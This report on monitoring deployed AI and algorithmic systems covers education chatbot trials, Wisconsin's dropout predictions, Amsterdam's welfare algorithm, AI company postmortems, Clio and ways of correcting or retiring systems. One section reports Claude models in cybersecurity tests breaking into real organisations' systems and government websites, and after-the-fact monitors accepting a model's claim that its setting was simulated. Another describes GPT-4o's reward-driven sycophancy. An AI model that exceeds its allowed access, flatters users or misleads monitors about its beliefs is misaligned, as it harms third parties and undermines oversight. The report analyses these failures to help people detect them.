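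About 15% of students with access used the assistant, and 40% of those had only one session. If those 15% accounted for the entire 4.12-point drop, they would have lost about 28 points each on average, which is implausible. Much of the effect, if it is real, must have reached students who never opened the tool. The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, suggests in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026) that offering the assistant may have signalled that AI was acceptable, and so led students to use other AI tools. Students in these classes also used the course website less and may have gone to fewer office hours. A usage dashboard would have missed these effects and shown an unpopular tool that seemed harmless, because students who never opened the assistant do not appear in its logs.

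The few users mostly asked for direct answers, explanations or solutions, which made up 73.8% of the 3,460 logged prompts. Only 0.7% of prompts asked for feedback on the student's own work, although the university had expected students to also use the assistant for feedback and practice quizzes. It has kept the tool in 40 courses and given their instructors guidance, and it is considering regular reports to instructors on how students use it. Because the university ran the trial before deciding whether to offer the tool to every instructor, it learned of the problem while the rollout was still small.

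Other AI tools have done better in universities. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), students learned more with tools that instructors had designed for their courses. These included a tutor that withholds final answers and a debugging partner that explains errors without writing code that counts towards a grade. The design of the tools may explain the better results, but the two trials also differed in their students and courses.

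Averages can hide harm in trials, as they can on dashboards. The Hechinger Report's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* describes a trial in Turkey with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students. Giving the teachers an AI assistant made no difference to average achievement, but external exam scores fell among students whose teachers had previously had weaker results. The researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the teachers' materials, so they can only guess why. One possibility is that stronger teachers revise what the AI writes, while weaker ones use it unchanged.

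### Wisconsin's dropout predictions

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System. It used more than 40 pieces of information about each student in grades 6 to 9 to predict who might not graduate. The department said the predictions could lead to interventions that keep students in school. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that schools received no instructions on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did.

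Perdomo and colleagues evaluated the system in 2023 using nearly a decade of data and found that it ranked students accurately by their risk of dropping out. To estimate whether it helped students, they used a regression discontinuity design, comparing students just above and just below the cut-offs between risk categories. These students have almost the same predicted risk, but their schools see different labels. If the label leads schools to help, students just inside the higher-risk category should graduate more often than those just outside it.

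The system may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data were also consistent with no effect. The method provides little evidence about students far from the cut-offs. There were no records of what schools did, so it is unclear whether they ignored the labels or responded with help that did not work. Better prediction would not fix either problem, and the two need different remedies.

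Perdomo and colleagues also argue that a state could direct help just as efficiently without individual scores, using only information about schools and districts, even if the individual predictions were accurate and effective help existed. Suppose there are ten schools with 100 students each. In two of them 30% of students drop out, and in the other eight 5% do. Helping everyone in the first two schools would reach 60 of the 100 future dropouts. If students within each school have similar risks, a list of the 200 highest individual scores would contain nearly the same people. Individual scores become more useful as the differences within schools grow.

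This is why Perdomo and colleagues favour improving conditions in struggling schools over more accurate prediction. This approach treats dropping out mainly as a result of where students live and learn. It also requires much less personal data and labels no child as a likely dropout. But the evidence does not show which changes to a school would work, so a state would need to test those too.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

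Amsterdam tried harder than most cities to make its Smart Check algorithm fair. The algorithm scored welfare applications and selected some for investigation of possible errors or fraud. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more genuine problems. It also wanted applicants who had done nothing wrong to have the same chance of being flagged, whatever group they belonged to.

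The developers left out characteristics such as gender and nationality, but an early version still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. Other information in an application can act as a substitute for nationality, so leaving it out does not eliminate the bias. The developers gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the bias shrank in tests on old data.

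In a live pilot in 2023, the bias reversed, and the system was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Past applications had been a poor guide to new ones, which the city could discover only by monitoring the system in use. Because the city had set its goals in advance, it could compare the results with them, and it ended the project.

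The Participation Council, which advises Amsterdam on behalf of welfare recipients, had questioned whether the city should use an algorithm to look for suspects among people asking for help. Equal error rates would not have answered that objection. Ending the project also did not settle whether the existing process was fair, because caseworkers have biases too, and the city would have to measure those.

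### Who sets the goals, and what happens when people disagree

CIRCLE (Schwartz et al.) starts from local goals but does not explain whose view should prevail when school leaders, educators and communities want incompatible things. In practice the decision usually falls to whoever has the legal authority or the budget, such as a school board, a university provost or a city government.

Evidence can settle disagreements about facts. If parents think a chatbot is lowering exam results and teachers disagree, a trial can show who is right. Other disagreements are about what the system is for. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it is, because it continues a long history of stigmatising "the dropout", with racial overtones. Wisconsin's department saw the same predictions as a way to get help to students in time. The critics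 object to the labelling itself, so neither a better AUROC nor a trial that found a small rise in graduation would bring the two sides closer.

Combining such goals in a single score hides the disagreement without resolving it. Suppose a school board gives equal weight to average test results and to the gap between strong and weak students. A programme like the one in Sierra Leone, which did well on one goal and badly on the other, could come out as neutral. It would be more honest for the board to report the two results separately and explain which it put first and why. It should also decide before seeing the data what result would make it stop the programme. Otherwise each side can later choose the measure that suits it.

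A formal decision may not end the dispute, because the staff who use a system have their own goals. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an argument by Cowgill and Stevenson that building social preferences into predictions can backfire, because final decision-makers who do not share those preferences may ignore the predictions altogether. If a district adjusts its chatbot to favour slow, guided practice, teachers under pressure to finish the curriculum could switch to another tool. The official chatbot's logs would then show falling use, but not which tool the teachers were using instead.

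People who don't use a system are easy to leave out when goals are set. Schwartz and colleagues recommend including extra non-users in trials and giving their answers more weight in the analysis. This matters in cases like Maryland's, where most students in the classes with lower grades had never opened the assistant.

### Monitoring a classroom without watching each child

Measuring goals such as independent thinking can require a lot of information about children. CIRCLE's limit on surveillance of individuals, which also rules out controlling their behaviour in real time, therefore matters most here. Schwartz and colleagues name three principles for staying within that limit, and a district could apply them to a classroom chatbot as follows.

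*Data minimisation* means collecting only the data needed to answer the question. The district does not need every conversation under every student's name to learn whether students ask for answers before they try a problem. Staff could read a random sample of 300 conversations each term with the names removed, record the kind of request in each, and delete the text. If 90 of the 300 begin with a request for the answer, the true share is probably between 25% and 35%, which is precise enough for most decisions about homework or training.

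*Proportionality* means that monitoring must be no more intrusive than the seriousness of the problem warrants. A slow rise in over-reliance may justify reading a sample of conversations, but would hardly justify recording every keystroke. A credible report that the chatbot has encouraged a child to self-harm could justify opening that child's full conversation.

*Purpose limitation* means that the district uses data only for the purpose it stated when it collected them. It should not use data gathered to evaluate the chatbot to punish students for cheating or to rank teachers. Doing so would be unfair and would make the measurements unreliable. Students who expect punishment will switch to a chatbot on their own phones, so the logs will show fewer problems even as the actual problem gets worse.

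The principles partly conflict with the rest of CIRCLE, which calls for monitoring the motivation, engagement and trust in AI of individual students and teachers. A district can reduce the conflict by surveying a sample of students anonymously and reporting only totals. But totals hide how smaller groups are doing. Suppose a school has 500 students, of whom 50 are still learning English. If the other 450 gain 2 points on a test and these 50 lose 10, the school average still rises by 0.8 points.

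Reporting each group separately would reveal the loss, but in small schools it could also identify individual students. If a school has only three students who are learning English, a figure for that group nearly discloses their individual results. A common safeguard is to withhold figures for groups below a minimum size, such as ten. The district could then combine the three with similar students at other schools, although it could no longer tell whether the problem was confined to one school.

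The tutor trials illustrate a trade-off between protecting students' privacy and learning how they use a tutor. In Sierra Leone, researchers removed identifying details from the transcripts, and students shared devices, so nobody could link a conversation to a test score. The researchers found that weaker students gained less, but could not tell what those students had done differently with Gemini. Google and Fab AI plan to link conversations to scores in future trials. In Tennessee, researchers matched messages to the exercise records of 563 students and found that students rarely asked for help after a mistake. To find this, they needed detailed records of individual children, which they gathered for a study with ethical approval and a defined end.

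### What trials and continuous monitoring can each detect

A school district can collect such detailed records for a limited trial, with consent, and rely on totals and small samples the rest of the time. Trials and continuous monitoring also suit different questions. Only a comparison group, which continuous monitoring alone does not provide, could have shown that the Tennessee programme raised scores slightly, or that grades fell in Maryland classes where few students used the assistant.

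A trial's result applies to the system as it was during the trial. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro in the last weeks of the Sierra Leone trial, so the result is an average over two models, and schools will soon use neither. Trials are also slow and imprecise. After two years and 53 groups, the estimate for Tennessee's second year still had a 95% interval from almost zero to about 0.17 SD, and estimates for single terms were too uncertain to distinguish good terms from bad ones. If the tutor had stopped loading in one school, monitoring could have revealed it within days, while the trial would have shown only a slightly smaller average effect.

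Monitoring can also show whether a software change had its intended effect on behaviour. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open by default, so students no longer had to click to open it. The message logs showed no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, which suggested that the extra click had not been the main obstacle to using it.

A district can combine the methods by introducing an update in stages and choosing at random which schools get it first. For a few weeks or months, the remaining schools serve as a comparison group, and the district can use data it already collects. With 18 schools, this could reveal a large change in how students use a tutor. It would probably not reveal a change in learning as small as the one in Tennessee. To detect that, the district would need to pool its results with those of many other districts.

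## Incident reports from AI companies

AI companies also try updates on a few users first, but they may release them to everyone within days. When something goes wrong, some companies publish a postmortem, an account of what failed, when and why. A good postmortem records what staff knew and decided at each point, so readers can often see which step of the monitoring cycle failed. Trials and surveys rarely record these details.

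### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Reward signals score a model's responses during training, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

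| Check before the full release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| A test for sycophancy | None existed |

Despite a few experts' negative impressions of an update, OpenAI chose to release it because its metrics were good. The company later called this "the wrong call".

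The failure was mainly in interpretation, because OpenAI knew before the release that testers were uneasy and gave this too little weight. Observation was also incomplete, because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

The A/B test probably deserved less weight than it got, because it was not independent of the training. OpenAI uses thumbs-up ratings as one of its A/B test metrics, and it had trained the updated model partly to earn them. The ratings could have improved because the model had become more helpful or more agreeable. Goodhart's law, which the NIST workshop participants raised, applies here. Users also rate an answer soon after they read it. Someone who asks whether to quit a job may like an enthusiastic yes and regret the decision months later, but the thumbs-up stays in the data. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first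 explanation, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Staff watched usage and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as expected. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a few days' exposure affected many people.

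OpenAI then changed its release rules, promising to block an update over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

One failure cannot show how often testers' doubts are justified. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it did not report whether testers had doubts about the others. If experts find something slightly off in every version, blocking each one would stop all releases. Finding out what the doubt is about would be less disruptive. Staff could, for example, compare the old and new versions' answers to a hundred personal questions.

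### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In August and early September 2025, three faults made the responses of Anthropic's model Claude worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces them to the systems that run the model, whereas OpenAI had trained a new behaviour into its model.

| Fault | Start | Effect | Main fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
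| A wrong setting made very unlikely words probable | 25 August | Some Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| New code for choosing words triggered a hidden bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips | 25–26 August | Worse responses from Haiku 3.5 and possibly other models | 4–12 September |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. As a hypothetical example of the difficulty, suppose 1% of users complain in an ordinary week, and 5% of users who encounter a fault complain. If the fault affects 0.8% of users, the overall complaint rate rises only from 1% to 1.03%. If it affects 16%, the rate rises to 1.64%, which is much easier to notice.

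The evaluations did not detect the decline either, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Sampling error would also have hidden the first fault in its early weeks. A score of 80% on 1,000 test questions has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong servers and half of those answers change from right to wrong, the score falls by only 0.4 points. Misrouting 16% of the questions would lower it by 8 points, but only if test questions are routed the same way as customers' requests. Anthropic ran regular evaluations, but not continuously on the systems customers were using.

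On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints rose sharply the same day, but staff did not immediately connect the two. The reports were confusing because once a user's request went to a wrong server, the next one was likely to go there too, so some users got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The other two faults caused different symptoms on different models, so together the problems looked like a random decline in quality.

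Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. They limit when engineers can look at users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. To reproduce a bug, engineers often need the exact request that failed, and in many cases they could not see it.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, but users' reports partly made up for that, so the failure to diagnose them mattered more. Anthropic knew about the complaints and about its own software changes but had no clear way to match the complaints to the changes. Practitioners in Leest and colleagues' focus groups had described the same gap.

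The compiler bug also shows how an incomplete diagnosis can lead to a harmful repair. In December 2024, engineers found that the system sometimes dropped the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, which then began to affect users. That bug was hard to trace because it came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether a debugging tool was running.

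Engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as well. This was sensible given the uncertain diagnosis, because undoing the change had little downside and leaving it in place could have harmed users. Anthropic also promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on its live systems, and better tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy.

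### Clio

Anthropic already had a way to study conversations without having staff read them. Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, introduced in December 2024, gives analysts descriptions of groups of conversations instead of the conversations themselves. It works as follows:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
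2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. The software discards groups that come from too few accounts or contain too few conversations.
4. A model gives each remaining group a title and a description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
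6. Software arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from "writing assistance" to a narrower topic within it.

Processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct topic, and 84% in a second set about harmful subjects. Some categories in the second set overlapped, and Claude's tendency to avoid writing such material may have made the set a poorer test. Reviewers also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. Most of the errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests.

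The Clio paper reports a privacy test on 5,000 conversations. An automated judge found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The last result may rest on only about 50 descriptions, if groups averaged 100 conversations, as the paper assumes in its cost estimates. Finding no private information in 50 descriptions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

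Clio can detect misuse that no single conversation reveals. It found many accounts requesting search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they belonged to a coordinated spam operation, and removed them. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected problems before the 2024 US elections and after releasing a model that could operate a computer.

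For this safety work, Anthropic turns off two of Clio's privacy protections, the minimum group size and the final check of descriptions. A small number of authorised staff can then trace results back to individual accounts. This is understandable, since banning a spammer requires identifying the account, but it means the promise that analysts see only patterns applies only to Clio's research use. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups.

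Another use was to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score conversations for harm and looked for groups where its scores disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The scoring model is also automated, so people need to check a sample of its scores too.

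Clio also cannot detect a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It cannot show what users did afterwards either. Tamkin and colleagues advise treating its results as leads to investigate, and warn that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. A later help page, Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, describes it as a way to study how people use the company's products and what effects AI has in the world.

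In principle, a similar method could have helped with the faults of August 2025, for example by grouping conversations in which users complained about an answer and showing which model and servers they had in common. The postmortem does not mention Clio. A fault with no obvious symptom would be hard to find this way, since most affected users would not complain.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

In March and April 2026, users again reported that Claude had become worse, this time mainly in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces the decline to three changes in the product built around the model.

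| Change | In effect | What Anthropic's checks had shown | Failed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude spent less effort on each task by default, so that it answered faster | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly less intelligent work, much shorter waits | Interpret |
| After an hour's pause in a session, a bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn instead of once | 26 March to 10 April | No problem in code reviews or automated tests | Observe and diagnose |
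| An instruction limited the length of Claude's messages | 16 to 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing | Observe |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic measured both sides of it correctly but misjudged which one users cared about more. Usage data could have supported the same mistake. Most users kept the lower setting even after Anthropic made it easier to change, but people often keep a default whether or not they like it. Anthropic reversed the change because of complaints.

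The bug was difficult to reproduce inside the company because many employees used a test version of Claude Code and two unrelated experiments helped conceal the problem. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. For the third change, a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop in one evaluation, which the original tests had not detected. Anthropic has since promised to run broad tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release risky changes gradually, and have more staff use the same version as customers.

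As in 2025, Anthropic could not at first distinguish the reports from normal variation, its own evaluations did not reproduce the problem, and several faults overlapped. The improvements it promised in 2025 may well have succeeded, since they mostly concerned the systems that run the model, and those systems worked properly in 2026. But the product around the model also needed its own tests.

Both postmortems credit users with helping to find the causes, and the 2026 one singles out those who sent feedback through the product or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. One such example can be more useful than many general complaints because engineers can run it on the old and new versions. The number of complaints is a much poorer guide. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that users accused OpenAI of making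 GPT-4 "dumber" as early as 2023, which OpenAI denied. If some users always believe that a model is declining, a company needs a baseline for complaints as well as for errors.

### OpenAI's goblins

Monitoring can also correctly measure a change that people have good reason to ignore. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits because users found it overfamiliar. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this did not seem especially alarming at the time, and occasional use of the word in a metaphor is harmless.

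The habit grew with later models. After the launch of GPT-5.4, staff looked again and grouped responses by the chatbot personality that users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned them about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses did. A general internet trend would have affected the personalities more evenly. Staff then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without words like "goblin", and found that the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score outputs with these words higher.

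That did not explain why other personalities mentioned goblins too. OpenAI tracked the habit during training and found that it grew at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy instructions. The model had apparently applied what it learned in one setting to others. Later training reused text that earlier models had written, which may have reinforced the habit.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. By then it had begun training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool to suppress it. Diagnosing the habit in November might have kept it out of GPT-5.5. If OpenAI investigated every odd word, it would find many and most would not matter. A reasonable threshold for investigating could depend on whether a habit grows from one model to the next, because growth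 suggests that training is reinforcing it.

### A faulty test setup and the model's own behaviour

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The incidents happened during cybersecurity tests, not customer use, and the models lacked the safeguards of released versions. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left them connected.

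Anthropic had already described three of the incidents in its July report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then saw them as closer to operational failures and said that Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. The September assessment revised this diagnosis. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but it does not fully explain why they continued despite strong evidence that the systems were real.

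To test whether a sincere mistake about the setting fully explained the attack, Anthropic restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. If it did, clearer evidence should have stopped the attack. Clearer evidence made little difference to Claude Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also concluded that in July it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

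Cutting off internet access would have prevented these incidents but would not have changed how the model behaves when another safeguard fails. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing records afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's statement that the setting was simulated. Its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour.

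### Failures that no report describes

Anthropic found the first three incidents only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed incidents of its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The review left out some runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered those runs in August while gathering records for METR, an outside AI evaluator, and found a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that in October Anthropic disclosed that its models had tried to get into or interfere with government websites, which it had also discovered from old test records.

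Incidents in ordinary use can go unnoticed too, and the published postmortems are probably a biased sample of them. Users can see flattery, stray Thai characters, forgetfulness and goblins. If an update made a chatbot slightly more likely to state the wrong dose for a medicine, few users would notice, and the company might never have a reason to write a postmortem. A company can also choose not to publish one. Counting published incidents therefore cannot show which company has the most failures, or whether interpretation fails more often than diagnosis.

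Two independent searches can be used to estimate roughly how many faults remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 20 faults in a set of records and a second team finds 15, including 12 that the first team also found. The first team found 12 of the second team's 15 faults, which suggests that it found about 80% of all the faults. That implies a total of about 25, and since the teams found 23 different faults between them, about two remain. The estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to detect.

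The postmortems are much stronger evidence about mechanisms. They give dates, shares of traffic and the sequence of decisions, some of which outsiders can check. For example, *Model output quality* (2025), a notice dated 12 September 2025 on Anthropic's status page, records that one of the faults also affected Opus 3, which matches the later postmortem. Admissions that embarrass a company, such as OpenAI's account of overruling its testers, are also fairly credible. Claims in a company's favour deserve more caution. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it never lowers Claude's quality because of demand, but readers of the postmortem cannot test that. Some users were also unconvinced by the 2026 account, and Fortune (2026) quotes complaints that the company had "gaslit" them before admitting a problem.

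Public criticism can improve incident reports. The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o episode "relatively thin". Three days later OpenAI published a second, which Willison (2025) welcomed as much more thorough and compared to a good postmortem of a service outage.

Outside investigators can go further because they can see records that the company did not choose to publish. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the cybersecurity incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR may see records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would have the same level of access to internal systems as employees. This makes it harder to leave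 out an inconvenient finding, but METR has the access because Anthropic agreed to it. A company that preferred not to be investigated could refuse such an agreement, unless the law required it to report.

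## When a finding calls for correction, redesign or a change of policy

The right response depends on what has gone wrong, and staff often have to choose one before they are sure. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o when the model began to flatter its users, because the company still wanted a chatbot that behaved as the earlier one had. Amsterdam ended its welfare algorithm project when the algorithm proved no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, which left the city with no good reason to run it.

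### Choosing between the three responses

Imagine a city housing office that uses a model to rank applications for urgent housing. Monitoring could turn up problems of very different kinds:

| Finding | What is wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Since an update, the model has treated every scanned medical letter as blank | The system has departed from a sound specification | Correct: repair the scanning and rank the affected applications again |
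| The model counts earlier phone calls to the office as a sign of urgency, as its designers intended, so people who find it hard to phone wait longer | The system meets its specification and still does harm | Redesign: remove or replace that input |
| The city's debt collectors have begun to use the ranking to decide whom to visit | Nobody authorised this use | Policy change: end the collectors' access |

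Staff can start by asking whether the harm would stop if the system met its specification exactly. If so, they should correct the system. If not, they have to ask whether any version of it would be acceptable for this purpose, in this setting and under the office's legal powers. A redesign makes sense only if such a version is possible. Otherwise the office has to change its policy on use, which may mean retiring the system.

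Specifications often leave things out. If the housing office never considered people who find it hard to phone, a model that ranks them low still meets its specification. Someone has to write the missing requirement, so this is a redesign even if the change to the software is tiny. Organisations have a motive to call such changes corrections, because a correction is cheaper and nobody has to admit that the original plan was poor. If staff keep correcting the same model, for example by recalibrating it three times in a year, its design probably doesn't suit the setting.

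A model can also stop helping clinicians even though its performance has not declined. Davis and colleagues point out that clinicians may notice this, and that a hospital can then revise or withdraw the model. None of these responses repairs past decisions, so families who lost their place in the queue because of a blank medical letter still need that place restored.

### Single-loop and double-loop learning

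The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön drew a similar distinction in *Organizational Learning* (1978). In single-loop learning, an organisation detects an error and corrects it while keeping its existing goals and policies. In double-loop learning, it also changes the goals, norms or policies that led to the error. Argyris usually illustrated this with a thermostat. Turning on the heat when the room falls below 20°C is single-loop learning, while asking whether 20°C is the right setting is double-loop learning.

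Correction is single-loop learning, and a change of policy is double-loop learning. Redesign is harder to place, but it is probably double-loop learning too on Argyris and Schön's definition, because the housing office changes its standard for recognising urgency even though it keeps its goal of helping the most urgent cases.

Argyris and Schön thought that most organisations were bad at double-loop learning, partly because it means criticising colleagues' or managers' decisions. Monitoring can make the problem worse, because a dashboard that engineers build from the specification will show little except departures from it. CIRCLE's return to its first stage is meant to prevent this.

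The distinction does not include a rule for when to question a goal. If an office reconsidered its definition of urgency after every complaint, it would never finish a ranking.

### From closer review to retirement

Responses also differ in how easily an organisation can undo them. The table starts with the easiest.

| Response | How to undo it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Closer review: people check more of the outputs | Stop the extra checks | A plausible suspicion |
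| Restriction: the system runs for fewer cases, or for none during a pause | Lift the restriction | A chance of harm high enough to outweigh the cost of doing without the system |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Reinstall the newer version | The problem began with a release, and the old version does better on the same cases |
| Recalibration | Restore the old formula | Recent outcomes show that risks are too high or too low, and a feedback effect does not explain the gap |
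| Retraining | Restore the old model, although users may have adapted and the new outputs may have affected later records | Enough recent labels that staff trust, and better results than recalibration on cases held back for testing |
| Retirement | Rebuild contracts, data feeds and skills | Whatever replaces the system will serve people better |

A redesign usually falls between retraining and retirement. The table ranks only the organisation's own steps. Closer review is easy to undo, but a wrong decision that affects someone during the review may not be. An organisation that suspects serious harm should therefore not work down the table from the top. It may have to pause the system before investigating.

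Restricting a model's use raises a question of fairness when the model gets worse for only one group. Davis and colleagues call this fairness drift, and say that hospitals lack guidance on when it justifies a pause. Switching the model off for the affected group protects those patients from bad predictions, but they lose whatever benefit it still gave them. That may be a good exchange if a doctor has time to assess each patient instead, but it may not be if the alternative is a longer wait.

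Pausing a system is easier when staff have already decided what will replace it. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends planning fallback methods for algorithms that make decisions during a study, such as when a health app should send a reminder. These algorithms' failures can spread quickly and silently, and the paper argues that monitoring alone is insufficient. An app that stops receiving data could, for example, send reminders at random times with a known probability. Researchers could later work out which decisions came from the algorithm and which from the fallback.

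Recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its predicted risks. A common method is:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

If an outcome's odds have halved for everyone, b is 1 and a is the logarithm of one half, about −0.69. A predicted risk of 40% then becomes 25%. Staff have to estimate only two numbers, so a few hundred recent outcomes may be enough. But recalibration keeps patients in the same order as long as b is positive, so it cannot fix a model that has begun to rank them badly.

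Retraining can restore the ranking, but it is riskier. Davis and colleagues warn that retraining on recent cases alone discards what the old model learned, can overfit a small sample, and may do no better than recalibration. Guan and colleagues describe a stability–plasticity dilemma, in which too much retraining destabilises a model and too little lets it decay. Retraining can also do harm when successful treatment has changed the labels, as in the hospital alerts discussed earlier.

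Statistical procedures can compare several updates to a model and pick the most accurate. According to Davis and colleagues, these procedures test for statistically significant differences, which may be too small to matter to patients, and do not check whether the chosen update is good enough to use. Staff have to check that themselves. If even the best update is not good enough, the hospital has to redesign or retire the model.

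Many hospitals can't use every option in the table. A vendor's licence may forbid local recalibration or retraining, and the vendor may not have documented how it trained the model. Such a hospital can check more outputs, restrict the tool or switch it off, and then ask the vendor to fix it. Davis and colleagues note that local drift has already forced the deactivation of some proprietary clinical tools.

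### Pausing on a suspicion

Suppose a suspected fault would do 50 units of harm a week if it were real. A pause would prevent all of that harm but cost 10 units a week, because staff would have to work without the system. The units could be hours of delay for patients, or anything else that puts both amounts on one scale. If p is the chance that the fault is real, the expected harm from carrying on for a week is 50p, while a pause costs 10 in either case. Pausing is therefore better when:

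50p > 10, or p > 20%

In general, the break-even chance is C / (e × H), where C is the cost of the pause, H is the harm from a real fault, and e is the share of that harm that the pause prevents. If the pause prevented only half the harm, the break-even chance would rise to 40%.

It can therefore be right to pause a system that is probably working properly. If staff paused whenever the chance of a fault was 25%, three pauses in four would be unnecessary, but the pauses would still do less harm on average than carrying on.

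The 20% in this calculation has no fixed relation to the 5% level of a significance test. A p-value leaves out the costs and how likely a fault was before the data came in. To include this prior probability, staff can multiply the prior odds of a fault by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the data are with the fault than without it.

The earlier system has 200 labelled cases a week and a normal error rate of 5%, which the fault would raise to 8%. Fifteen errors in a week are about three times as likely with the fault as without it, and 17 errors are about eight times as likely.

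| Situation | Errors in 200 cases | p-value | Chance of a fault beforehand | Chance afterwards | Expected harm from carrying on | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A risky update has just gone out | 15 | 0.08 | 10% | 25% | 12.7 | Pause |
| Nothing has changed recently | 15 | 0.08 | 1% | 3% | 1.5 | Carry on |
| Nothing has changed recently | 17 | 0.02 | 1% | 8% | 3.9 | Carry on |

The result in the top row justifies a pause and the one in the bottom row does not, even though only the bottom one is statistically significant.

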